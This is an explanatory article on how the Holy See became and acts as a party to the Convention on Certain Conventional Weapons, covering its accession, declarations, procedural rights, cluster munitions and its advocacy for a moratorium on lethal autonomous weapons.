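# The Holy See as High Contracting Party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

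## How did the Holy See, which is not a UN member, become a party to the Convention?

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church under the Pope, joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1997 by the procedure open to any state that had missed the original signing period. It is not a member of the United Nations and has no vote in the General Assembly. The Convention, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. States also use its meetings in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

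### A framework with separate protocols

The main text of the Convention contains no rules on particular weapons. Its articles deal with scope, joining, amendment and withdrawal. The weapon rules sit in protocols, annexed agreements that each party accepts separately:

- Protocol I (1980) bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body.
- Protocol II (1980) restricts landmines, booby-traps and similar devices. The parties tightened it in 1996, and a state already party to the old version has to consent to Amended Protocol II separately.
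- Protocol III (1980) limits the use of incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV (1995) bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons.
- Protocol V (2003) deals with explosive remnants of war, meaning unexploded and abandoned munitions.

A state that has formally bound itself to the Convention is called a High Contracting Party, or usually just a "party". The parties' main conference is the Review Conference, which is normally held every five years and can set mandates and adopt protocols. The first, in 1995 and 1996, produced Protocol IV and the amended mines protocol. The second, in 2001, extended the Convention to civil wars, as the International Committee of the Red Cross recounts in the foreword to its edition of the treaty, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). The seventh took place in November 2026.

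The parties can also assign a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses it and drafts text under a mandate from them. Such a group negotiated Protocol V in 2002 and 2003, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War*. Another group has the mandate on autonomous weapons.

### The Holy See and Vatican City State

Vatican City State is the small territory in Rome that a treaty with Italy created in 1929. The Holy See is sovereign over it but separate from it. The Holy See makes treaties and sends diplomats in its own name, and only sometimes acts for the territory. Vatican City State's *Accession to international conventions* includes examples of both. The Holy See joined the UN Convention against Corruption in 2016 "in the name and on behalf of Vatican City State", while its 2022 accession to the Paris Agreement is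 listed without those words.

The party to the CCW is the Holy See. The UN's list of parties uses that name, and the Holy See entered it in the box for the High Contracting Party in its *National annual report* (2006) on the mines protocol. The report's contact point is the Secretariat of State, the department that runs papal diplomacy. The territory comes up once, in the Holy See's statement on joining that it was acting in keeping with "the particular condition of Vatican City State". This is probably a reference to the 1929 treaty, which makes the territory neutral.

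The Holy See's mission in Geneva represents it at the Convention's meetings. The head of the mission is titled Permanent Observer to the United Nations in Geneva, a post Archbishop Ettore Balestrero held in 2025 (Independent Catholic News, *Holy See urges nations to ratify UN anti-landmine convention*). The title is a little misleading here because it describes the mission's status at the UN, whereas the same diplomats attend the Convention's meetings as the delegation of a party.

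### The legal route

States could join the Convention either by signing and later ratifying it or by acceding to it. Under Article 3, it was open for signature in New York for twelve months from 10 April 1981. The Holy See was not among the fifty states that signed. Laos signed in November 1982, almost seven months after the deadline, through an administrative oversight, according to the depositary's record, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. That signature was not valid, so Laos had to accede instead.

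That other route is accession, which means joining a treaty without having signed it in time. Article 4 opens it to "any State" that has not signed, whether or not it belongs to the UN. Other states outside the UN had joined before the Holy See. Switzerland ratified in 1982, twenty years before it entered the UN, and Liechtenstein ratified in 1989, a year before it entered. UN members do not become parties automatically. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists Indonesia, Iran and Ethiopia among the many UN members that have stayed out.

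An acceding state first decides to join under its own constitutional procedures. The International Committee of the Red Cross guide for governments, *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, notes that this usually involves parliament, a step that does not apply to the Holy See. The head of state or government, or the foreign minister, then signs an instrument of accession, which the state deposits with the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary. The state must also consent to at least two protocols at that time, so that it cannot join without accepting rules on specific weapons. The Convention binds the state six months after deposit. The state can accept further protocols at any time, and each becomes an integral part of the Convention for that state.

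On the day it acceded, the Holy See accepted well over the minimum number of protocols: all three original protocols, the new protocol on blinding lasers, and the amended protocol on mines.

### Who counts as a state

All this assumes that the Holy See is a state, or close enough to one for Article 4. The Secretary-General has to form an initial view on such questions, and a United Nations summary of depositary practice explains how this came about. There is no doubt about the status of UN members and parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The difficulty arose with entities that appeared to be states but could join neither group because a permanent member of the Security Council opposed them for political reasons. A number of them joined the UN's specialised agencies, where there is no veto, and so were in substance recognised as states. Treaty drafters responded with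 the "Vienna formula", which also opens a treaty to members of those agencies and of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The Holy See would qualify under that formula because it has been a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1957. The Convention is broader still, as it is open to "all States". For treaties with that wording, the Secretary-General follows the practice of the General Assembly, which by 1997 had long treated the Holy See as a non-member state with a permanent observer.

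Legal scholars reach a similar conclusion by another argument. James Crawford, in *The Creation of States in International Law* (2006), treats the Holy See as both an international legal person in its own right and the government of Vatican City. The main evidence for its separate legal personality is that it continued to exchange envoys and conclude agreements with governments between 1870, when Italy took Rome, and 1929, although it had no territory of its own. Skeptics focus on Vatican City instead. Geoffrey Robertson, a human rights barrister, argues in *The Case of the Pope* (2010) that it fails the ordinary tests of statehood, partly because it has no permanent population in the usual sense.

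Robertson's objection has some force as an account of Vatican City. It has less against the 1997 accession, because the party is the Holy See and treaty practice has contradicted the objection for decades. The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, counted the Holy See as that treaty's 122nd "State Party" in *Holy See Ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999). UN papers on the CCW also call it a state, without comment. The United Nations' *List of States Which Have Notified the Depositary of Their Consent* (2003), which covers Amended Protocol II, includes the Holy See between Guatemala and Honduras. The United Nations (2007) summary record shows that the president of the Third Review Conference in 2006 named it among the 26 "States" that had by then accepted Protocol V. These examples don't prove statehood in the abstract, but they do show that the people running the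 treaty saw no problem with counting the Holy See as a state.

### Palestine's accession, and the objections to it

The Holy See and the State of Palestine are the two UN observer States, non-members that can take part in the UN's work but not vote. Palestine acceded to the Convention on 5 January 2015 and accepted Protocols I and III, the minimum of two. Eleven days later, Canada, Israel and the United States each sent the depositary a note disputing that Palestine could accede. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons* reproduces all three notes.

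The states gave somewhat different grounds in their notes. Canada wrote that Palestine does not meet the criteria of a state under international law. Israel added that Palestine also lacked the capacity to join under the bilateral Israeli-Palestinian agreements. The United States said that accession is "limited to sovereign States" and that it would not consider itself in a treaty relationship with Palestine. Palestine replied to each of them on 6 February 2015 by citing General Assembly resolution 67/19 of 2012, which had given it observer State status. The United States sent another note in March 2018, this time about Protocol V, and Palestine replied a year later by citing the same resolution, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* records.

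Canada also argued in its note that the depositary's role is technical and administrative, and that each party decides for itself whether a newcomer qualifies. On that view, the notes could not keep Palestine out, and they have not done so. UNODA lists it as a High Contracting Party like any other. An objecting state can still refuse to have treaty relations with the newcomer.

No party sent such a note about the Holy See. The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces the notes about Palestine and has none about the Holy See. The UN's web page for the Convention has none either, but it is weaker evidence because it also omits the notes about Palestine. The lack of objections is not surprising, since Canada, Israel and the United States all had diplomatic relations with the Holy See by 1997 and could hardly have called it incapable of making treaties. If Canada is right that the parties judge for themselves,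 the Holy See's position rests on no party having disputed it, which is a firmer basis than any theory of what the Holy See is.

### Dates of consent

| Instrument | Holy See's consent | In force for the Holy See |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, with Protocols I, II and III | 22 July 1997 | 22 January 1998 |
| Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | 22 July 1997 | 30 July 1998 |
| Amended Protocol II (mines) | 22 July 1997 | 3 December 1998 |
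| Amendment to Article 1 (civil wars) | 9 December 2002 | 18 May 2004 |
| Protocol V (explosive remnants of war) | 13 December 2005 | 12 November 2006 |

The dates in the right-hand column follow from the rule that a new protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has consented to it. The Holy See consented early each time, so it had to wait for other states. Protocol IV came into force only on 30 July 1998, according to the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*. The date for the amendment to Article 1 comes from the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, and the date for Protocol V comes from the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre*. The Holy See was the sixteenth to consent to Protocol V, so it was one of the twenty whose consent brought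 the protocol into force.

The sources conflict on when the amended mines protocol took effect for the Holy See. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* gives 22 January 1998. That cannot be right, because the protocol was not in force until 3 December 1998, as another page of the Dutch Treaty Database confirms. The other early joiners all have the December date. Someone seems to have copied the Convention's date by mistake.

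A second discrepancy appears in the Holy See's own account. When it accepted Protocol V, it recalled having acceded to the Convention and "its first four Protocols" on 16 June 1997, five weeks before the date in the UN's records. The Holy See (2005) gave no reason for the earlier date. It probably signed its instrument on 16 June and deposited it in New York on 22 July. The ICRC's model instrument has a line for the place and date of signature, which need not match the date of deposit, and a gap of some weeks between Rome and New York would be ordinary. This is an inference that no published document confirms. The July date governs for legal purposes because Article 5 counts the six months from deposit, and six months from 22 July 1997 is the January date in the table.

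### The declarations of 1997, 2002 and 2005

The Holy See attached separate written declarations to its accession, its acceptance of the amended Article 1 and its acceptance of Protocol V. None of them is a reservation, which a state uses to exclude or change an obligation. Reservations can draw objections from other parties. Sixteen European states objected when the United States accepted Protocol III in 2009 and reserved a right to use incendiary weapons against some targets among civilians. The Holy See's declarations do not reduce its obligations, so they gave other parties no reason to object.

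The 1997 text is the most critical. In it, the Holy See calls the changes made to Protocol II, on mines, "insufficient and inadequate" and says it is acceding to support every effort to ban anti-personnel mines outright. It loosely describes itself "as a signatory", though it never signed, and praises the Convention as an important instrument of humanitarian law.

The complaint was fair, because Amended Protocol II still permits anti-personnel mines, though it requires those outside marked, fenced and guarded minefields to have self-destruct features. John Paul II had asked for more in January 1997, when he told ambassadors that a legal instrument with control mechanisms should eliminate such mines and that "everything must be done to build a safer world". The declaration six months later ends with nearly the same phrase. Vatican Information Service's *Holy See Signs Ban on Land Mines, Offers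 $100,000 to Victims* (1997) reported that in December the Holy See signed the Ottawa Convention, a separate treaty that bans the mines, and gave $100,000 to the Red Cross for mine victims. The Holy See ratified the treaty on 17 February 1998, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Holy See*, and later reported that it had no mines to destroy.

According to the dates in the Dutch database, only eight states had consented to Amended Protocol II before the Holy See, so the Holy See helped bring into force a text it was calling inadequate. In Goose (2007), *Statement on the Mine Ban Treaty, CCW Ninth Annual Conference of States*, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch later told the parties that the amended protocol was "largely irrelevant" and, where it was relevant, largely inadequate. But the protocol does not conflict with the Ottawa Convention, and it also covers anti-vehicle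 mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not cover, so a state that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines lost nothing by accepting the protocol's weaker rules on both kinds.

The Holy See also had a habit of criticising treaties as it joined them. When it joined the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, it called some of their provisions "less satisfactory in substance" and regretted that the conference had stripped the second protocol of much of its humanitarian content, in a declaration reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Because the Holy See has no arsenal to give up, its accession can mainly offer encouragement to other states. It again spoke of encouraging them when it acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2002, according to Vatican Information Service's *Holy See Accedes to Convention Against Biological Weapons* (2002).

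The 2002 declaration differs in that it interprets a clause. As first written, the Convention covered wars between states and certain wars of national liberation. The 2001 amendment to Article 1 extended it to internal conflicts, and governments wary of outside interference secured a safeguard in paragraph 4. Under that paragraph, nothing in the Convention may affect a government's responsibility, "by all legitimate means, to maintain or re-establish law and order". A government fighting rebels might try to use this as an exemption, arguing that its means were legitimate under its own law and that the Convention therefore did not restrict them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* reproduces the declaration, in which the Holy See accepted the amendment on the understanding that the clause must conform to humanitarian law, the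 UN Charter and other international rules. On that reading, international law determines which means are legitimate, so a government could not rely on its own law to claim an exemption.

One party's understanding does not bind the others, but this one is on file with the depositary. Ninety parties have accepted the amendment, and the database lists only one other declaration, from Mexico, on what counts as an internal conflict.

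In 2005 the Holy See was again critical, though more mildly than in 1997. It welcomed Protocol V as a sign that the Convention was a "living instrument", but said that "one could have wished for a greater incisiveness" on the problems that unexploded munitions cause. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then head of the Geneva mission, had already told the other parties on 24 November that the Holy See would have preferred a stronger text but would ratify this one. In the same speech he asked for two things that Protocol V did not provide: early negotiations on mines other than anti-personnel mines, and a moratorium on the use of sub-munitions (the small bomblets that cluster weapons scatter), with a mandate to study them. The Holy See deposited its consent to Protocol V nineteen days after the speech.

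## What may a party do in the Convention's meetings that an observer may not?

Only a party can propose changes to the Convention, help decide whether to call a conference, hold office at one, or block a decision by objecting. An observer, meaning a state, organisation or group that attends without being a party, can usually speak and circulate papers, though the parties can restrict both. The Holy See is an observer State at the UN, but it takes part in the Convention's meetings as a party.

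### Amendments and new protocols

Under Article 8, given in full in the International Committee of the Red Cross edition of the treaty, any party may propose an amendment to the Convention or to a protocol it has accepted. It sends the proposal to the depositary, who forwards it to all the parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the depositary must convene one. The minimum of eighteen mattered when the Convention had few parties, but a majority of the current 128 is 65. The Holy See's answer counts the same as any other party's. A state outside the Convention cannot start this process, and the depositary does not ask for its view. Such a state is entitled only to an invitation to the conference as an observer.

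Only parties can adopt an amendment to the Convention, and only those that have accepted a protocol can adopt an amendment to that protocol. The Holy See has accepted all the protocols, so it could take part in amending any of them.

Any party may also propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover, and the same majority can call a conference to consider it. The depositary invites all states, including non-parties, and the conference may agree on a protocol "with the full participation of all States represented". Non-party states may likewise "participate fully" when a Review Conference considers a new protocol. On that wording, the Holy See could have taken a full part in the discussion of blinding lasers in 1995, two years before it acceded, but it could not have used Article 8 to propose the subject. It is less clear whether full participation includes the power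 to block adoption, especially at a Review Conference, where the wording covers only "consideration" of the proposal.

### Office, speaking and papers

The rules of procedure set most of the other differences between parties and observers. The Fifth Review Conference adopted the current rules in December 2016, according to the United Nations report of that conference. The table follows an earlier version, the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006). Delegates in 2026 used the same numbering as this draft for the right of reply and the chapter on observers.

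| | Party | Non-party state | EU, UN bodies, Red Cross | Non-governmental organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold office | Yes | No | No | No |
| Count towards the quorum | Yes | No | No | No |
| Speak | Yes | As an observer | As observers in the deliberations | If the president invites them and the meeting approves |
| Reply to another speaker | By right | By right | If the president allows it | If the president allows it |

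The officers are the president, ten vice-presidents, and the chairs and vice-chairs of the committees. They form the General Committee, which helps the president run the conference, and their states also make up the committee that edits the texts. The Holy See is eligible for all of these posts, but in practice regional groups take turns nominating the president, so it would need a group's backing for that post. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) recorded that the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate for 2026. The Non-Aligned Movement then found no candidate, and the Western group put forward Julian Thöni, the Swiss disarmament ambassador, five months before the conference.

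Observers as well as parties may submit working papers, which circulate under an official meeting number. In the United Nations document list for the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, paper number one is by the International Committee of the Red Cross, an observer, and number two is by China, a party. The European Union submitted its *Working paper* (2025) jointly with eight states. A party's paper may still carry more weight. When the parties renewed the mandate on autonomous weapons in 2023, they told the experts to take account of "proposals presented by High Contracting Parties", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. The experts could consider an observer's ideas only under the vaguer heading of "other options".

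Parties may also attend meetings that are closed to observers. Plenary meetings are normally public, but working groups normally meet in private, and a committee can do the same to negotiate. The parties held talks on that same mandate in private in 2023, and campaign groups could not follow them.

### The Group of Governmental Experts

Most of the work on autonomous weapons takes place in the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets for ten days a year. Its mandate requires the group to follow the Review Conference's rules of procedure, with the necessary changes, and to work and adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2025). The Holy See can therefore speak there as a party, submit proposals and withhold its agreement from the report.

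The group has none of the powers in Article 8. It cannot adopt a protocol or an amendment, and whatever it drafts goes to the parties, who need not act on it.

### Consensus in practice

The parties have come to make all their decisions by consensus, including those on their agendas, although the word "consensus" does not appear in Article 8 or in the 2006 rules on decisions. Under Rule 34, the conference decides "in accordance with Article 8", and under Article 8 it adopts new protocols in the same manner as the Convention itself, which the negotiators adopted without a vote in 1980. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has drifted "from an aspiration to a requirement" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, a disarmament diplomacy newsletter article).

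A decision by consensus passes if none of the 128 parties formally objects, so a party that stays silent or stays away does not block it. Any party can block a decision by objecting, which gives the Holy See the same formal power as the United States or Russia.

The power to block a decision is much more useful to a government that is satisfied with the existing rules, because it only has to refuse. The Holy See generally wants new rules, so it needs every other party not to object. It can threaten to reject a text it finds too weak, but carrying out the threat would leave no text at all. A delegation with no weapons at stake would also find it hard to hold out alone against governments that have them. Russia had no such difficulty in November 2026, when its refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was enough to get the word removed from the new mandate on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026,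 *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

A new protocol binds only the parties that accept it. If a war involves a state that has not accepted it, Article 7 keeps the other belligerents bound by it among themselves, but that state owes nothing under the protocol unless it chooses to apply it. Russia, for example, could let the others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and never join. Governments probably block protocols anyway because an adopted protocol would still affect the states outside it. Other governments, courts and campaigners could judge those states by an agreed standard, and those states' allies might refuse to operate alongside weapons that the protocol banned.

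### The dispute over observers in 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda at the first session in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

The dispute was three years old by then. Russia's objection to observers had forced the parties to hold their whole 2023 meeting in informal mode, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes the same outcome a year later. In November 2025 the parties to Protocol V had no consensus on an agenda or the rules of procedure, according to the United Nations (2025) report of their conference. The meeting of all the parties that week opened only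 to take the administrative decisions needed to continue the Convention's work in 2026, according to the Chinese text of the United Nations (2025) report.

At the preparatory committee in September 2026, Russia argued that Chapter X of the rules, which deals with observer organisations, gives them no automatic right to speak in plenary. Its delegate also complained of "accusatory, politicized statements" against parties. Russia agreed to confirm the rules for that one meeting if the organisations kept to their own subjects in speeches and papers and accused no party of anything. It also asked for parties to speak before observer organisations, and the chair replied that this had long been the practice. These statements come from a machine-made transcript published by the United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), which is not an official record.

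Russia had tightened its terms by the annual conferences on Protocol V and Amended Protocol II on 12 and 13 November. It wanted to confine observer organisations to a single segment at the end of the day, and to stop the whole segment if any party reported a breach of the conditions. Both conferences ended without adopting an agenda.

Løvold identifies the European Union as the main target of the limits. It has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. But the limits would have applied to every observer organisation. The organisations at the parties' 2025 meeting included the Red Cross, a Geneva demining centre, two UN bodies, and seven academic and campaign groups, among them Stop Killer Robots. Six non-party states also attended as observers: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Myanmar, Thailand, Vanuatu, and Egypt, which signed the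 Convention but never ratified it. These states attend under Rule 1, not Chapter X, so the November terms would probably not have covered them, although Russia had complained in September about observer states too.

The 2006 wording partly supports Russia. Non-governmental organisations may speak only at the president's invitation, with the meeting's approval, and on matters in which they have special competence. The European Union and other organisations with observer status in the General Assembly may take part "in the deliberations" without these conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a speaking slot after the deliberations are over. The United Kingdom objected that such a slot "implies that they have nothing to add". Ireland called the Russian terms "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany and other EU members argued that the terms would take powers away from the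 president. The United States, which sided with Russia against a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, also objected to the terms.

Russia's timing makes sense because one objection can hold up the whole meeting before it has confirmed its rules. After that, the president decides who speaks, and under Rule 20 the president's ruling on a point of order stands unless the conference overrules it. If overruling takes consensus, Russia could not overrule the president alone.

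Nobody proposed to limit what parties could say. All 27 EU members are parties, and each could have condemned the war in its own statement. The Holy See's right to speak was not at risk either, and the Russian terms would have given it and every other party the power to end the observers' segment. The conference eventually reached its main business, and the parties negotiated the final text on autonomous weapons in a closed meeting.

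### What a party owes

In return for these rights, a party must comply with each protocol it has accepted. It must also make the Convention known in its country and include it in military instruction, which is a small task for the Holy See because its only soldiers are the Swiss Guard. A party can withdraw on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war ends.

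The Holy See has made some of these obligations enforceable in its own territory. According to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a Vatican City law of July 2013 sets a minimum of twenty years in prison for anyone who, in an armed conflict, uses or orders the use of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. The law names anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

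Amended Protocol II also requires a report every year. The Holy See's report of October 2006 consists of a cover sheet and a page of ticked boxes. It marks all seven forms, on subjects such as mine clearance, legislation and technical cooperation, as "unchanged", in most cases since 2005. The Holy See has never had mines, so it had little else to report. It also ticked the box that lets other parties and organisations see the report.

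States that attend a Review Conference share its costs whether or not they are parties to the Convention. Parties pay according to the UN scale of assessments, adjusted because the Convention and the UN have different members, and non-party states that accept an invitation pay at their own UN rate. The United Nations (2011) draft rules for the next Review Conference kept this arrangement. The scale depends mainly on national income and has a minimum rate of 0.001 per cent. The Holy See's share is probably at or near that minimum, or about ten dollars for every million in costs. Other parties have been slower to pay. In 2024 and again in 2025, the parties urged one another to meet their financial obligations.

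### The test case of cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, many of which do not explode on landing and later kill civilians. The Holy See's attempts to restrict these weapons are a good test of what a party without an army can obtain. In its November 2005 speech on Protocol V, the Holy See appealed "again" for a moratorium on their use, but the parties did not agree to one.

A year later the Holy See used its right to make proposals. Together with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden, it asked the Third Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. The conference could not reach consensus on the mandate and agreed only to more expert discussions. Norway then invited willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, and these negotiations became known as the Oslo Process.

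The Holy See joined the core group of states that ran the process, and The Monitor credits it with a leading role and with seeking the strongest possible text. All of its five partners from 2006 except Sweden were also in the core group.

Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008), a state could participate fully in the Oslo Process's final conference, in Dublin, only if it had subscribed to the Wellington Declaration, a statement of the treaty's aims from that February. Other states could attend as observers. A government that opposed a ban could therefore watch the negotiations but not block them, whereas any party to the CCW can block a proposal even if it does not share the proposal's aim.

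The result was a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. The Holy See signed and ratified it on 3 December 2008, the day it opened for signature, and was among the thirty states whose ratifications brought it into force in August 2010. In 2011 and 2012 the Holy See served with Zambia as joint coordinator for the treaty's general status and operation. It has also argued for a strict reading of the text, saying that a party may not let another country store cluster munitions on its territory or move them through it, and that the ban should extend to investment in their production.

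Talks in the CCW continued despite the 2008 treaty because the United States, Russia and China had not joined it. They ended in November 2011 with a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many newer ones. Its supporters argued that it would at least restrict the largest stockpiles, which the 2008 treaty did not cover. Its opponents, many of them parties to that treaty, answered that it would legitimize weapons they had just banned. About fifty states opposed the draft, and it failed for lack of consensus. This time the consensus rule worked against the military powers, though the opponents had little to lose by blocking the draft because they already had their own treaty.

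The magazine America reported an address to a Review Conference in which Archbishop Tomasi called humanitarian law a safety measure "not to be weakened". He also expressed concern at the lack of consensus on cluster munitions and certain mines. The magazine dates the address to 14 November but gives no year. Review Conferences were in session on that day in both 2006 and 2011, but the warning against weakening the law fits 2011 better, when the conference was considering a weaker text.

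The Holy See got the ban it wanted on cluster munitions through a coalition working outside the CCW. Its seat in the CCW had allowed it to make the proposal there and find partners for it. The 2008 treaty still does not bind the United States, Russia or China, and the CCW has no protocol on cluster munitions that they could join instead.

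## How has the Geneva mission used its seat in the talks on autonomous weapons?

The Holy See's mission in Geneva has used its seat mainly to make a moral case against autonomous weapons, in speeches and working papers going back to 2014. It first asked the parties for a ban, and more recently for a moratorium until they conclude a binding treaty. In November 2026 the Seventh Review Conference agreed to neither, but it told the expert group to draft an instrument of some kind.

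### From a ban to a moratorium

The talks began in May 2014 as informal meetings of experts. Archbishop Tomasi told the first meeting that machines could not replace people in decisions over life and death. In 2016 the Holy See submitted a paper making the case for prohibition. That December, the parties decided at the Fifth Review Conference to create the formal Group of Governmental Experts, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) cites that decision.

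Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, called for a ban at the parties' annual meeting on 22 November 2018. Glatz reports in *Vatican official* that Jurkovič wanted states to act before the weapons became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare". He also reminded the parties that they had prohibited other weapons. Glatz gives the landmine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as examples, but neither came out of the Convention. Protocol IV would have been a better example for Jurkovič's argument, because the parties banned blinding lasers before armies had brought them into general use.

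The mission's warnings became more technical in 2021. On 3 August it told the expert group that swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones could put civilians in cities at high risk, according to Catholic Review. It also warned that drones working without direct supervision might pick the wrong targets because of a bias learned from limited data.

In December 2021 the Holy See submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3), to the Sixth Review Conference. The title used the expert group's own term, "normative and operational framework", for whatever rules might come out of its work. Monsignor John Putzer spoke for the Holy See at the conference on 15 December. The expert group had failed to agree on a way forward the week before, which Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement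 on killer robots* (2021) attributed to resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia.

By 2023 prevention had become harder to argue for. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, quotes Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu, then head of the mission, warning that year of "the proliferation and a growing use of such technologies" in conflicts. A moratorium suits that situation better than a preventive ban, because it asks states to stop something they have already started. Nwachukwu's successor, Archbishop Balestrero, addressed the expert group in March 2024 and again on 26 August, when he renewed the Holy See's call for a moratorium, as the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reported. The moratorium was to last until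 states had concluded a binding treaty.

### Choices and decisions

Balestrero's August statement relies on a distinction that Pope Francis drew at the G7 summit in June 2024. A machine makes a "choice" when it picks one of several options by applying fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also make a "decision", which involves conscience and a readiness to answer for the result. An autonomous weapon that fires whenever a sensor image matches a target profile closely enough makes a choice in this sense, but nobody has decided that the particular person in the image should die.

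In 2021 the mission called the human capacity for moral judgment "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and denied that anyone could program it into a machine. In March 2024 Balestrero told the experts that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot "be held accountable for their actions" (Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024)). That leaves it unclear who is accountable for an attack that no person decided on.

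One reply is that a human does decide, but earlier. The commander who launches the weapon decides to let it attack anything that fits a description, within a certain area and for a certain number of hours. To counter this, the Holy See has to argue that such a general decision does not cover the individual victims. That would at least be consistent with its record on landmines, since the person who lays a mine does not choose who steps on it. Its argument is weaker when the description is narrow and the area is empty of people, as when a warship's defences fire at incoming missiles far out at sea.

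In the official text of his August statement for the Holy See, Balestrero welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna that April and described the growing public awareness of the issue as a "conscience publique" that "cannot be ignored". He was probably alluding to the Martens clause, an old principle that the Convention's preamble repeats. Under the clause, "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in war even where no treaty covers their case. Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has by itself. If it has any, the Holy See can argue that the law already restricts autonomous weapons, even without a new treaty.

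### The expert group's report of September 2026

Balestrero was speaking in the first year of a three-year mandate. In 2023 the parties had told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts therefore had to work out what the rules might contain while leaving open whether those rules would be legally binding. They met for thirty days in all and worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

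The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, as In den Bosch told the preparatory committee a few days later, according to the United Nations transcript. He listed what the agreed elements cover:

- a description of the weapons
- confirmation that humanitarian law applies to them
- a requirement of human judgment and control, so that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life
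- measures on responsibility and accountability

Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced changes at the last minute, with "important paragraphs deleted". The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on the group's future work, but it did not recommend a treaty.

Statements or papers by the Holy See from the expert group's 2025 and 2026 sessions are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that it was silent, because the chair also held many informal consultations, which leave little public record. The Holy See did not block the group's report. In February 2026 it repeated its call for a moratorium in another Geneva body, the Conference on Disarmament, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

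### The working paper of November 2026

On 30 October 2026, seventeen days before the Review Conference opened in Geneva, Pope Leo XIV himself encouraged the parties to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, 2026).

The mission's working paper for the conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, is more detailed and slightly more modest. The Holy See asks the parties to build on the expert group's report and turn what they have learned into a concrete framework. States would immediately observe a moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons while they negotiated a legally binding instrument. According to *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), an article on the Spanish Catholic news site InfoVaticana, this instrument would prohibit some systems and regulate the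 rest.

The prohibition would cover systems that "target human beings" and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For all other systems, the Holy See's general standard is that life-and-death decisions "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). The phrase comes from Leo's May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, as a comparison with Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) shows. The Holy See also revived a proposal it first made in 2021 for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence to oversee the development of such systems.

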